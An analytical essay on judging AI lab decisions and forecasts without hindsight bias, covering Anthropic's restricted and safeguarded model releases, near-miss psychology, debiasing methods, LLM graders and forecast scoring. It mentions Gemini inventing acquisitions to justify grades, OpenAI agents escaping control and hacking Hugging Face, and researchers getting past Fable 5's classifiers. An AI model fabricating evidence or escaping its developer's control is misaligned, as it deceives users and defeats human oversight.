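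The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

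Using Epoch AI's result to review the April decision is mostly not hindsight. Anthropic could already test the model's skill at exploitation on 7 April, so the result helps to check whether the company described that skill accurately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Both findings support the reason for keeping the model from the public, but they give less support to the idea that defenders needed this particular model, since earlier ones were already good at finding flaws.

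Anthropic's emphasis may have shifted slightly between April and May. The April announcement presented finding and exploiting flaws side by side, and its headline number was the thousands of flaws found. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had most concerned the company. The May account may well be accurate, but a reviewer should give more weight to internal messages from March, if Anthropic ever publishes them.

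Supporters of the restriction can point to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which says that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. This shows that the programme did something useful, but not that an open release would have caused harm or that the restriction was necessary for the repairs. Anthropic could have given the partners the same free use of a public model, though attackers would then have had it too.

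Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. Even if the two models had been equal, a release with a 5% chance of disaster would probably be followed by a few weeks without one. The lack of a catastrophe is also less informative than it was for GPT-2, because companies were repairing their software during those weeks.

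In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin asks whether his own early explainer was too alarming and puts the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. A reviewer can reasonably share that estimate and still approve of the restriction, since a 50% chance that the abilities were as dangerous as they looked was plenty of reason for a precaution with few downsides.

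### Releasing Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but with added safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to carry out these high-risk requests.

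The two decisions about this class of model don't by themselves show that the April restriction was needless or the June release reckless, because Anthropic's options had changed. In April, Anthropic said it lacked adequate safeguards, and in June it had safeguards to test. It had said in April that wider release would depend on having adequate safeguards, but it set no measurable standard and decided for itself when it had met that condition.

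The tests were the best argument for release. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn a reward for finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and none had succeeded. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none of them. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, so most customers would get nearly the full benefit of the model. Some harmless requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, would also be diverted to a weaker model, but a weaker answer harms a user far less than a successful attack harms its victims.

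Anthropic's announcement also contains the best argument against the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. The company had a commercial interest in launching, and had chosen most of the testers. An obvious alternative was to wait a few weeks while the institute continued testing, and the announcement doesn't explain why Anthropic rejected it.

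This decision was closer than the one in April. Anthropic had good evidence that the safeguards worked against ordinary misuse, but weaker evidence that they worked against patient experts, who are most able to do serious damage. Release was defensible on 9 June, but so was a short delay, whose drawbacks would probably have been small compared with the value of what the institute might have found.

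The consequences came within three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. Their method made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on both models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

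The useful evidence for judging the release is the kind of bypass that Amazon found. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. A critic could say that the release failed within a week, and a supporter could say that the government's change of mind proved it safe, but both would be judging the decision by its result.

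Anthropic had also said at the launch that it didn't expect perfect safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer had put the chance of someone finding a minor bypass in the first week at 80% if the safeguards were strong and 95% if they were weak. Finding one would then multiply the odds that the safeguards were weak by only about 1.2. If the chances for a universal jailbreak were 2% and 30%, finding one would multiply those odds by 15. Knowing that "someone broke it in three days" therefore settles little without knowing how serious the bypass was.

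Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to call the bypass minor. The company says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but stops harmless requests more often.

A reviewer should judge the shutdown separately. Customers lost access for more than two weeks, but the shutdown should count against the decision only as far as Anthropic could have foreseen it. The company had worked with officials for weeks, and the president had signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June. The reviewer would want to know whether anyone at Anthropic asked the relevant agencies how they would react to a reported bypass. Anthropic later promised the government more access to models and safeguards before release, which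 is sensible but doesn't prove that the earlier arrangement was careless.

Anthropic has kept the same division since. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that only vetted organisations can use, while the public gets a Fable version with safeguards.

### When a lucky escape looks like safety

Nobody has reported serious harm from the Fable bypass, and people can easily be reassured by an escape of this kind. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examines near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In its first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure.

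In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small, so a lower estimate could have justified the riskier choice. But their choices may have changed only because they felt safer, and asking them to estimate the probability would not have revealed that.

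An invented example shows how a near miss should change an estimate. A reviewer thinks a lab's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. The chance that someone breaks them after a release is 5% if they are strong and 40% if they are weak. If someone does break them, whether serious harm follows is a matter of luck, with a 50% chance.

| What happens after the release | Chance that the safeguards are weak | Chance of serious harm from a similar release |
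|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 11% |
| Nobody breaks the safeguards | 39% | 9% |
| Someone breaks them, without serious harm | 89% | 18% |
| Someone breaks them, with serious harm | 89% | 18% |

The last two rows are identical because the two cases differ only in luck. A near miss is as strong a warning about the safeguards as a disaster, but participants in Dillon and Tinsley's first study treated it like a success.

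How people describe a near miss also seems to affect how they judge risk. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin say that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. A research summary on PreventionWeb distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones, and reports that people judge the same facts about a hazard differently depending on which kind they have experienced. After a hurricane turns away from a town, for example, one resident may think the town is safe and another that it was nearly destroyed.

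The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how good outcomes can hide a risk. Foam had come off on many earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When a piece broke off during Columbia's launch and hit the wing, a NASA team decided not to study the possible damage. Louie and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake after the disaster, blaming that one decision and overlooking the wider problems at NASA behind it.

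Before treating an AI incident as a near miss, a reviewer has to find out whether luck or design prevented the harm. Anthropic says it deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon method reached only that margin. If so, the design worked and the incident is mildly reassuring. The July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face is harder to excuse. The agents had already escaped the company's control, and unless some other safeguard limited what they did next, the lack of lasting harm doesn't count in favor of OpenAI's containment.

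## Which debiasing methods work, and can AI models do the grading?

The most reliable way to reduce these biases is to hide the outcome from the judge. When that isn't possible, it helps to have the judge explain how things could have turned out differently. Warning people about them does very little. Language models can do some of the grading, but outcome information tends to bias their grades too.

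### Warnings and instructions

The easiest method is to tell judges about the bias and ask them to set the outcome aside, but Fischhoff concluded that such warnings have no discernible effect. That conclusion fits the experiment by Salmen and colleagues, who explained hindsight bias to all 90 participants before they began.

Participants read short scenarios, such as one in which researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical that could strengthen or weaken it, and estimated the chance of each outcome. When they weren't told what happened, they put the chance of the "actual" outcome at 49.8% on average. This rose to 58.9% when they were told the outcome and instructed to answer as if they didn't know it.

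They were also bad at noticing their own bias. After each estimate, they said whether it looked more like foresight or hindsight. Their answers depended mainly on which version of a scenario they had seen first, even though their estimates depended on whether they were shown the outcome. A reviewer's claim to have ignored the outcome is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### Taking the outcome out of the question

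Salmen and colleagues then took participants who had just answered with the outcome on the page, showed them the same scenario without it, and asked them not to use it. Their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, almost the same as that of people who had never known the outcome. According to the leading memory theories of hindsight bias, this shouldn't have worked.

The researchers explain this by suggesting that people infer what they should consider from how a question is presented. If the page states the outcome prominently, they assume it is relevant, even when instructed to ignore it. If the outcome is removed, they infer that a different answer is now appropriate.

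Two weeks later, 64 of the participants answered again without being shown the outcome. They gave 63.2% for scenarios where they had last answered after seeing the outcome and 54.2% for the others, so people seem to stay close to the last answer they gave.

This is only one experiment, mostly with students. Its introduction told participants how foresight and hindsight estimates usually differ, so they may have lowered their numbers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But the method takes little effort. After a model release, a reviewer can delete the result from the question and write down an answer before discussing the release with anyone.

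### Hiding the outcome

A stricter method is to give the judge only the file as it stood on the day of the decision. A judge who doesn't know the outcome can't be influenced by it. For example, players in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment paid more attention to effort when they had not yet seen the result.

Such a judge is hard to find. Anyone qualified to judge forecasts about AI and mathematics, for example, has probably heard about November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The method works better when the outcome doesn't make the news, as with a minor release or a forecast about an obscure benchmark. Hiding the outcome also withholds any legitimate evidence it could provide, so the judge should see it after recording a verdict and explain any change to that verdict.

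### Explaining what did not happen

If the judge already knows the outcome, the best-supported method is to "consider the opposite", which means writing down how other outcomes could have happened. People who learn an outcome tend to remember the facts that fit it, and they often stop at the first good explanation. Explaining a different outcome makes them think about the facts they neglected.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, gave people accounts of scientific experiments. Those who had to explain how an experiment could have produced the opposite result showed less hindsight bias. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, told clinicians which of several competing diagnoses had proved correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct. Roese and Vohs note that giving these reasons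 reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective and cite further support from accounting, law and policy analysis. But they give no effect sizes, so their review doesn't show whether the method removes most of the bias or only a little.

In the invented case where criminals used a lab's model in a cyberattack, a reviewer might write that the criminals could have chosen an easier tool, or that the lab's monitoring could have caught their first attempt. Two or three such alternatives are probably enough, because asking for more can backfire. In experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and others, people who had to think of ten ways events could have gone differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. They seem to have concluded that if alternatives were so hard to think of, the outcome must have been almost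 inevitable. The effect disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something else, such as the lighting in the room.

Other laboratories need to confirm these results. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned his data, and journals later retracted several of his papers. Stopping at two or three reasons is still sensible because it also saves time.

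Roese and Vohs warn that an "if only" thought can increase hindsight bias if it supplies a satisfying cause for the outcome. For example, "If only the lab had run one more test, it would have caught the flaw" explains the accident, and so makes it look more predictable. Reviewers should probably look for ordinary ways the same decision could have ended differently, rather than the one change that would have prevented the accident.

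### Old notes and parallel cases

Davies (1987), in *Reduction of Hindsight Bias by Restoration of Foresight Perspective*, tested whether people judge more fairly when they return to what they thought before they knew the outcome. Roese and Vohs list the study among those that support considering the opposite. The method requires notes made before the outcome, which can preserve the reasons behind a forecast as well as the forecast itself. Ajeya Cotra had to reconstruct her reasons for her revenue forecast. A person who rereads only the notes that fit the outcome may become more biased.

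Another method is to rate two versions of the same decision side by side, one that ended well and one that ended badly. The evidence is indirect. Outcome bias was smaller among the students in Baron and Hershey's study, who rated both versions, than in the replication, where each person saw only one. But the two studies differed in other ways, and any students who simply repeated an earlier answer would have seemed less biased without necessarily judging more fairly.

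A reviewer can use this method even when only one outcome occurred, by writing an alternative outcome. Someone who condemns a release after an attack can rate the same release as if six months had passed without incident. If the ratings differ, the reviewer has to explain what the attack revealed about the lab's reasoning that the file didn't already show.

### Accountability for reasoning or for results

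People may also judge more carefully if they have to answer for their judgments. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and sound reasoning, and whose views they don't know. If people know what the audience believes, they tend to move towards it. If they learn about the audience only after making up their minds, they tend to defend their decision. An investigator who has to explain an AI accident to angry politicians is therefore badly placed to judge the lab fairly.

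Earlier laboratory studies mostly suggested that it was better to hold people accountable for their reasoning than for their results. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports more mixed results from the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy or both. Over ten months, the accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew. But the reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. People accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

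Holding people accountable for their results rewards luck, especially when there are few results, while holding them accountable for their reasoning can reward impressive explanations for poor forecasts. Tournament forecasters answer many questions, so their luck partly averages out. An AI lab makes only a few major release decisions a year, so reviewers should give more weight to its reasoning. The tournament measured how well people predicted the future, not how fairly they judged the past, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

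### When forecasters ask AI for a grade

Some forecasters now ask language models to grade their predictions. At the end of 2025, the newsletter writer dantaylorwatt had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grade 16 predictions about AI for *AI predictions 2025 report card*. They gave overall marks of 6, 6.8 and 8 out of ten.

Gemini gave ten out of ten to the prediction that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI startup, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of a company called Synapse AI. Gemini had invented both the purchase and the company. The other two models gave the prediction one and zero. Gemini also invented a crash in AI valuations to justify a nine for the prediction that the investment bubble would start to deflate. When challenged, it replied that it had wanted to provide a "hindsight" justification for the grade. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but it is easy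 to check that these events never happened.

This was one person's test of models that are now a year old. He gave himself 6.8, the same as Claude's mark, but this doesn't independently confirm that Claude was right, because he printed his marks below the models' and often explained them by agreeing with one of the three. Many of the predictions, such as the claim that a task would become "trivial", were also too vague to have a correct mark.

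### Do language models show hindsight bias?

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 older models and found hindsight bias in all of them. The average bias score was 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, and individual models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026), which used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told it that one outcome had happened and asked what it would have predicted. Some prompts also told the model to ignore the outcome and judge from the situation alone.

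The table shows how far the average estimate moved from the one the same model gave without being told the outcome. The last column is the sum of two differences that Jhang reports.

| Model | Told to ignore the outcome | Not told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 points | +46.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |
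| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

With the instruction, none of the six models showed hindsight bias on average, and five overcorrected. Without it, three models raised their estimates by more than 45 points.

Those three may have misunderstood the question. When Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol what had happened and simply asked how likely it was, the model always answered 100%, which is reasonable for a known fact. It may have read the question about its earlier prediction the same way. But a grader that makes this mistake will rate every breakthrough as obvious, so users should test a prompt's wording before relying on the marks.

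Overcorrection can also make grades unfair. Suppose a model would estimate a breakthrough's probability at 12% if it weren't given the outcome, but estimates 8% when it is. A forecaster's 24% is then three times the model's estimate instead of twice, so the forecaster may get too much credit.

Jhang also tested whether it helps to ask a model for five weighted estimates and average them, instead of asking for one. People sometimes become more accurate when they average several of their own guesses. When the models were also told to ignore the outcome, averaging raised the estimates of five of the six models. It reduced Gemini's bias at high effort from −4.0 points to +0.5, but it created a bias in gpt-oss-120b, which went from 0.0 to +6.2.

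### Knowledge from training is harder to ignore

In Jhang's experiment, the models learned the outcome from the prompt. A model that grades AI forecasts may instead have learned the outcome during training, and telling it to ignore the outcome then works less well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Without that instruction, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers predated the end of their training. The instruction closed 48% of that gap in accuracy.

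It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. AI breakthroughs do too, so models may be just as bad at ignoring them.

The remaining gap could have arisen because the later questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. They measured the average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two scored similarly on questions whose answers neither could have known, so DeepSeek's advantage probably came from knowing the answers.

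A model can use the outcome in its grading even when its written explanation seems free of hindsight, so reading the explanation isn't a reliable way to detect the bias. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

Instructions can even increase bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, had two models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared these with the same models' "blind" answers, given when the text didn't mention race or gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When the researchers asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race and gender, the difference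 grew to 9.24.

Sending a censored version of the case to a fresh copy of the model worked, because the copy couldn't use information it had never received. Christian and Mazor tested this method on bias from race and gender and on the tendency to side with the user, but outcomes can be removed in the same way. A person or a simple program should remove them, because models told to ignore race and gender consulted a fresh copy in about a third of cases at most, and they sometimes left in clues such as "she".

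### How to use a model as a grader

A grader needs to know the outcome to decide whether a predicted event happened, but can judge the reasoning behind the prediction more fairly without knowing it. The two tasks should therefore take place in separate conversations.

For the first job, the model should give a source for every event it mentions, and a person should open each source. Doing so would have exposed Synapse AI at once. The forecaster should also present the predictions as someone else's, because models tend to favour their users.

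For the second job, the best grader is a model whose training ended after the forecast but before the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for whether a model has already learned an outcome. The model gets only a name and a date, and can answer "unknown". Asked whether Amazon's capital spending went up or down in the third quarter of 2020, one model put about 97% on "up", which suggests that it had learned the outcome in training. A model that answers "unknown" is a better candidate, though information this test doesn't detect could still affect its grades.

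Web search can also reveal the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that about 1.65% of the search results given to an AI forecaster contained later information. These leaks did not materially change that system's measured accuracy. But at that rate, if leaks were independent, a grader that read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one, and the risk is probably higher for a famous breakthrough. It is safer to turn search off and supply documents from the time.

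Models have a big advantage over human judges because they can judge the same case repeatedly without remembering it. A reviewer can submit a lab's file in three fresh conversations, once with a good outcome, once with a bad one and once with none. If the file contains everything relevant that the lab knew, any consistent difference in the model's marks for the lab's reasoning is outcome bias. This only works if the model doesn't already know the real outcome.

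None of these experiments tested models as graders of AI forecasts or lab decisions. For now, models are better suited to a first round of grading that people then check.

### Which methods to use

The rankings below are a judgement based on this evidence. Ease of use is rated for the first week after a surprising model release, and 1 is best in both columns. A reviewer with half an hour could delete the outcome from the question, write two reasons why the outcome might have been different, and record a verdict before reading any commentary.

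| Method | Evidence that it reduces bias | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the outcome from the judge | 1: an unknown outcome can't influence the verdict | 6: few qualified people will have missed the news, though an older AI model may have |
| Give two or three reasons for other outcomes | 2: it helped in several fields, but some bias remained | 3: takes a few minutes |
| Delete the outcome from the question and answer again | 3: removed nearly all the average bias in one small experiment | 2: takes a minute |
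| Return to notes from before the outcome | 4: some experimental support | 5: impossible without notes |
| Hold people accountable for both reasoning and results | 5: a large trial, but of forecasting and not of judging the past | 7: has to begin before the release |
| Compare a good and a bad ending | 6: indirect evidence only | 4: the reviewer has to write the missing ending |
| Warn people or tell them to ignore the outcome | 7: little or no effect on people, and unreliable with AI models | 1: takes one sentence |

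## How can AI forecasts be scored so that luck counts for less?

Luck counts for less when forecasters give probabilities, answer many questions that don't all depend on the same event, and have to beat a simple rule such as "the trend will continue". The best-known scorecards for AI predictions meet only some of these conditions, so a score such as 57% or 65% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

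### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The table shows the scores for two forecasts of an AI breakthrough.

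| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

The second forecaster gave the breakthrough 2.5 times the probability, so if it happens, the result favours that forecaster by 2.5 to one. The two logarithmic scores then differ by about 0.9, the natural logarithm of 2.5. Adding logarithmic scores over several independent questions is equivalent to multiplying these ratios.

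The Brier and logarithmic scores treat very confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. The Brier score also gives little weight to skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the coin flips averages about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. A grader who cares about capability surprises should therefore report the logarithmic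 score too.

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes the breakthrough has a 25% chance expects a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875 if she says so. She expects 0.21 if she says 10% and 0.25 if she says 50%. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p.

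Some natural-looking formulas reward dishonesty. Suppose the score were the distance between forecast and result, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance, but states a probability of q, would expect a score of 0.25 + 0.5q, so she would do best by saying 0%. Counting how often forecasters were on the right side of 50% is no better, because it gives the same mark to 10%, 25% and 49%.

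### Why one question says little

If p is the true chance of the event, the same expression shows how far scores measure skill. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that the first part is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the difference between two people's scores depends on how close each person's forecast was to p. It adds that this works only in the long run.

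The more accurate forecaster may need many questions to score better reliably. If the true chance is 25%, the forecaster who said 10% still gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times out of four. She would have the better total score about 23% of the time over 20 independent questions of the same kind, and about 4% of the time over 100.

With many contestants, the best one is even harder to find. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with around 100 questions and found that the winner is less likely to be one of the few best forecasters than people would think, because there are usually many fairly good contestants and one of them is likely to be lucky enough to beat the best. Rankings of AI models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) gives the example of two models that solve 50% and 50.5% of tasks on average.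 On a test of 500 tasks, the better one would come first only about 55% of the time. The paper's correction reduces the inflation in the winner's score but doesn't make such closely matched models much easier to rank.

### Prizes for coming first

A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty if only the top scorer wins a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

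Some contestants try to win instead of making each forecast as accurate as possible. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, admitted to choosing answers "to maximize my probability of winning." The winner of a 2017 basketball contest built a second model to predict what his competitors would submit. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that tournaments on Metaculus encouraged people to distort their probabilities and withhold information, and that another site, Good Judgment Open, used a scoring rule that wasn't proper.

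Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can strictly reward honesty unless chance plays a part in choosing the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is (1 + own score − other's score) / 2, where scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). In the example above, the first forecaster has about a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly says 80%, and 49.4% if she says 95%. For a contest with many questions, the organisers can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

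After an AI surprise, journalists and podcasters look for the person whose prediction was closest, so their attention works much like a prize that only one forecaster can win. This gives a forecaster who wants to be famous an incentive to state extreme views, even if doing so would lead to a worse Brier score on average.

### Twenty questions that count as two

Asking more questions helps much less when the same development settles many of them. If AI companies find a better way to train models, then revenue and scores in mathematics, programming and science may all rise within months. Anyone who expected slow progress will then be wrong on all of these questions.

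Averaging scores over many questions reduces the effect of luck, but less so when the scores are correlated. The average of n independent scores has 1/n of the variance (a measure of chance variation) of a single score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is only as reliable as one from n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Even a thousand such questions would count as fewer than two. If the correlation is only 0.1, the 20 questions count as about seven.

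The formula assumes that all scores vary equally, every pair of scores has the same correlation, and the grader weights each question equally. The relevant correlation is between the scores, or between the differences in two people's scores, because forecasts on the same subject don't necessarily go wrong together. The 0.5 is only an example. The correlation was probably lower for AI Digest's survey about 2025, since the errors were not all in the same direction.

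In the 2022 forecasting tournament, four results on AI each favoured the experts over the superforecasters, by ratios of between two to one and four to one. Multiplying the ratios, which treats the results as independent, gave about 65 to one. If the correlation between the results was 0.5, the four count as only 1.6 independent results, and the combined ratio falls to roughly five to one.

Gambling can also improve a forecaster's chance of winning a contest when the questions are correlated. In a hypothetical contest, each of 20 questions has an 80% chance of a "yes" if there is a burst of AI progress and a 20% chance if there isn't, and the chance of a burst is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes a burst says 80% every time, and expects a score of 0.16 if it comes and 0.52 if it doesn't. The gambler does worse on average (0.34),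 but if some contestants bet on a burst and others bet against it, one of the gamblers will almost always win.

Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with questions that all depend on who wins an election. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that one event can't decide every result. This would also help with AI forecasts, but not as much, because AI progress has been fast in most recent periods. Adding questions about regulation, employment or public opinion would help too, since someone who expects everything to happen quickly will probably get some of those wrong.

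### Six ways to grade *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI could develop from mid-2025 to superintelligence. They included many checkable numbers because they thought claims about the future were too often vague. Several people have since graded the scenario, with very different results.

| Grading | What the grader measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
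| Forum post, autumn 2025 | Delay behind the story | About one month |
| Story's authors, February 2026 | Speed of progress, averaged by category | About 65% of the story's pace |
| Same predictions, averaged one by one | Speed of progress | Mean 75%, median 84% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Share of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead or on track | 27, or 51% |
| Story's authors, August 2026 | Speed of progress, with a revised set of predictions | 70% to 90% |
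| Story's authors, November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | Five months ahead |

The first result comes from *Checking in on AI-2027*, which called the story's predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". The best-known figure, 65%, comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story. It means that developments the story fits into 12 months would take about 18 in reality, not that 65% of the predictions came true.

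The other averages differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the story was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction separately gives computing power almost half the weight. The group averaged within categories first because it thinks computing power is a less important sign of progress than what AI can do. Another good reason is that correlated predictions add less information, so seven about the same data centres provide much less evidence than seven about different things. The choice also made the group look worse, so it probably wasn't self-serving.

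Individual results depended on similar choices. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The result for METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete was easier to dispute, because it depended on which version of the forecast was used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' own model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. A grader should score the forecast against the graph, because that is what readers saw, but the 104% figure is better evidence about the reasoning behind the forecast.

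The lowest mark, 17%, was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI software research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the story's authors, explained that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the story has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5, and they later learn that it really rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift grew by as much as they predicted, but a grader who compares the final 1.3 with the story's starting point will find no progress. A single percentage can't show that the forecast was right about the change but wrong about the level.

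By August, according to Todd, events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. Part of the increase came from real progress, particularly in revenue. But the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where AI had fallen well short. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but less so for judging the forecasters, because their early mistakes should still count.

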